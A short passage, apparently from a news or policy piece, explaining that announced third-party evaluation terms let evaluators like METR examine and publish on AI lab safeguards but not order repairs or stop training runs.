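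The terms announced so far let evaluators examine a safeguard and, within limits, publish what they find, but not order a repair or stop a training run. If METR reported that a monitor had stopped working, Anthropic or OpenAI could still decide the repair was too expensive, but would have to defend that decision to its customers, its board and any regulator that read the report.
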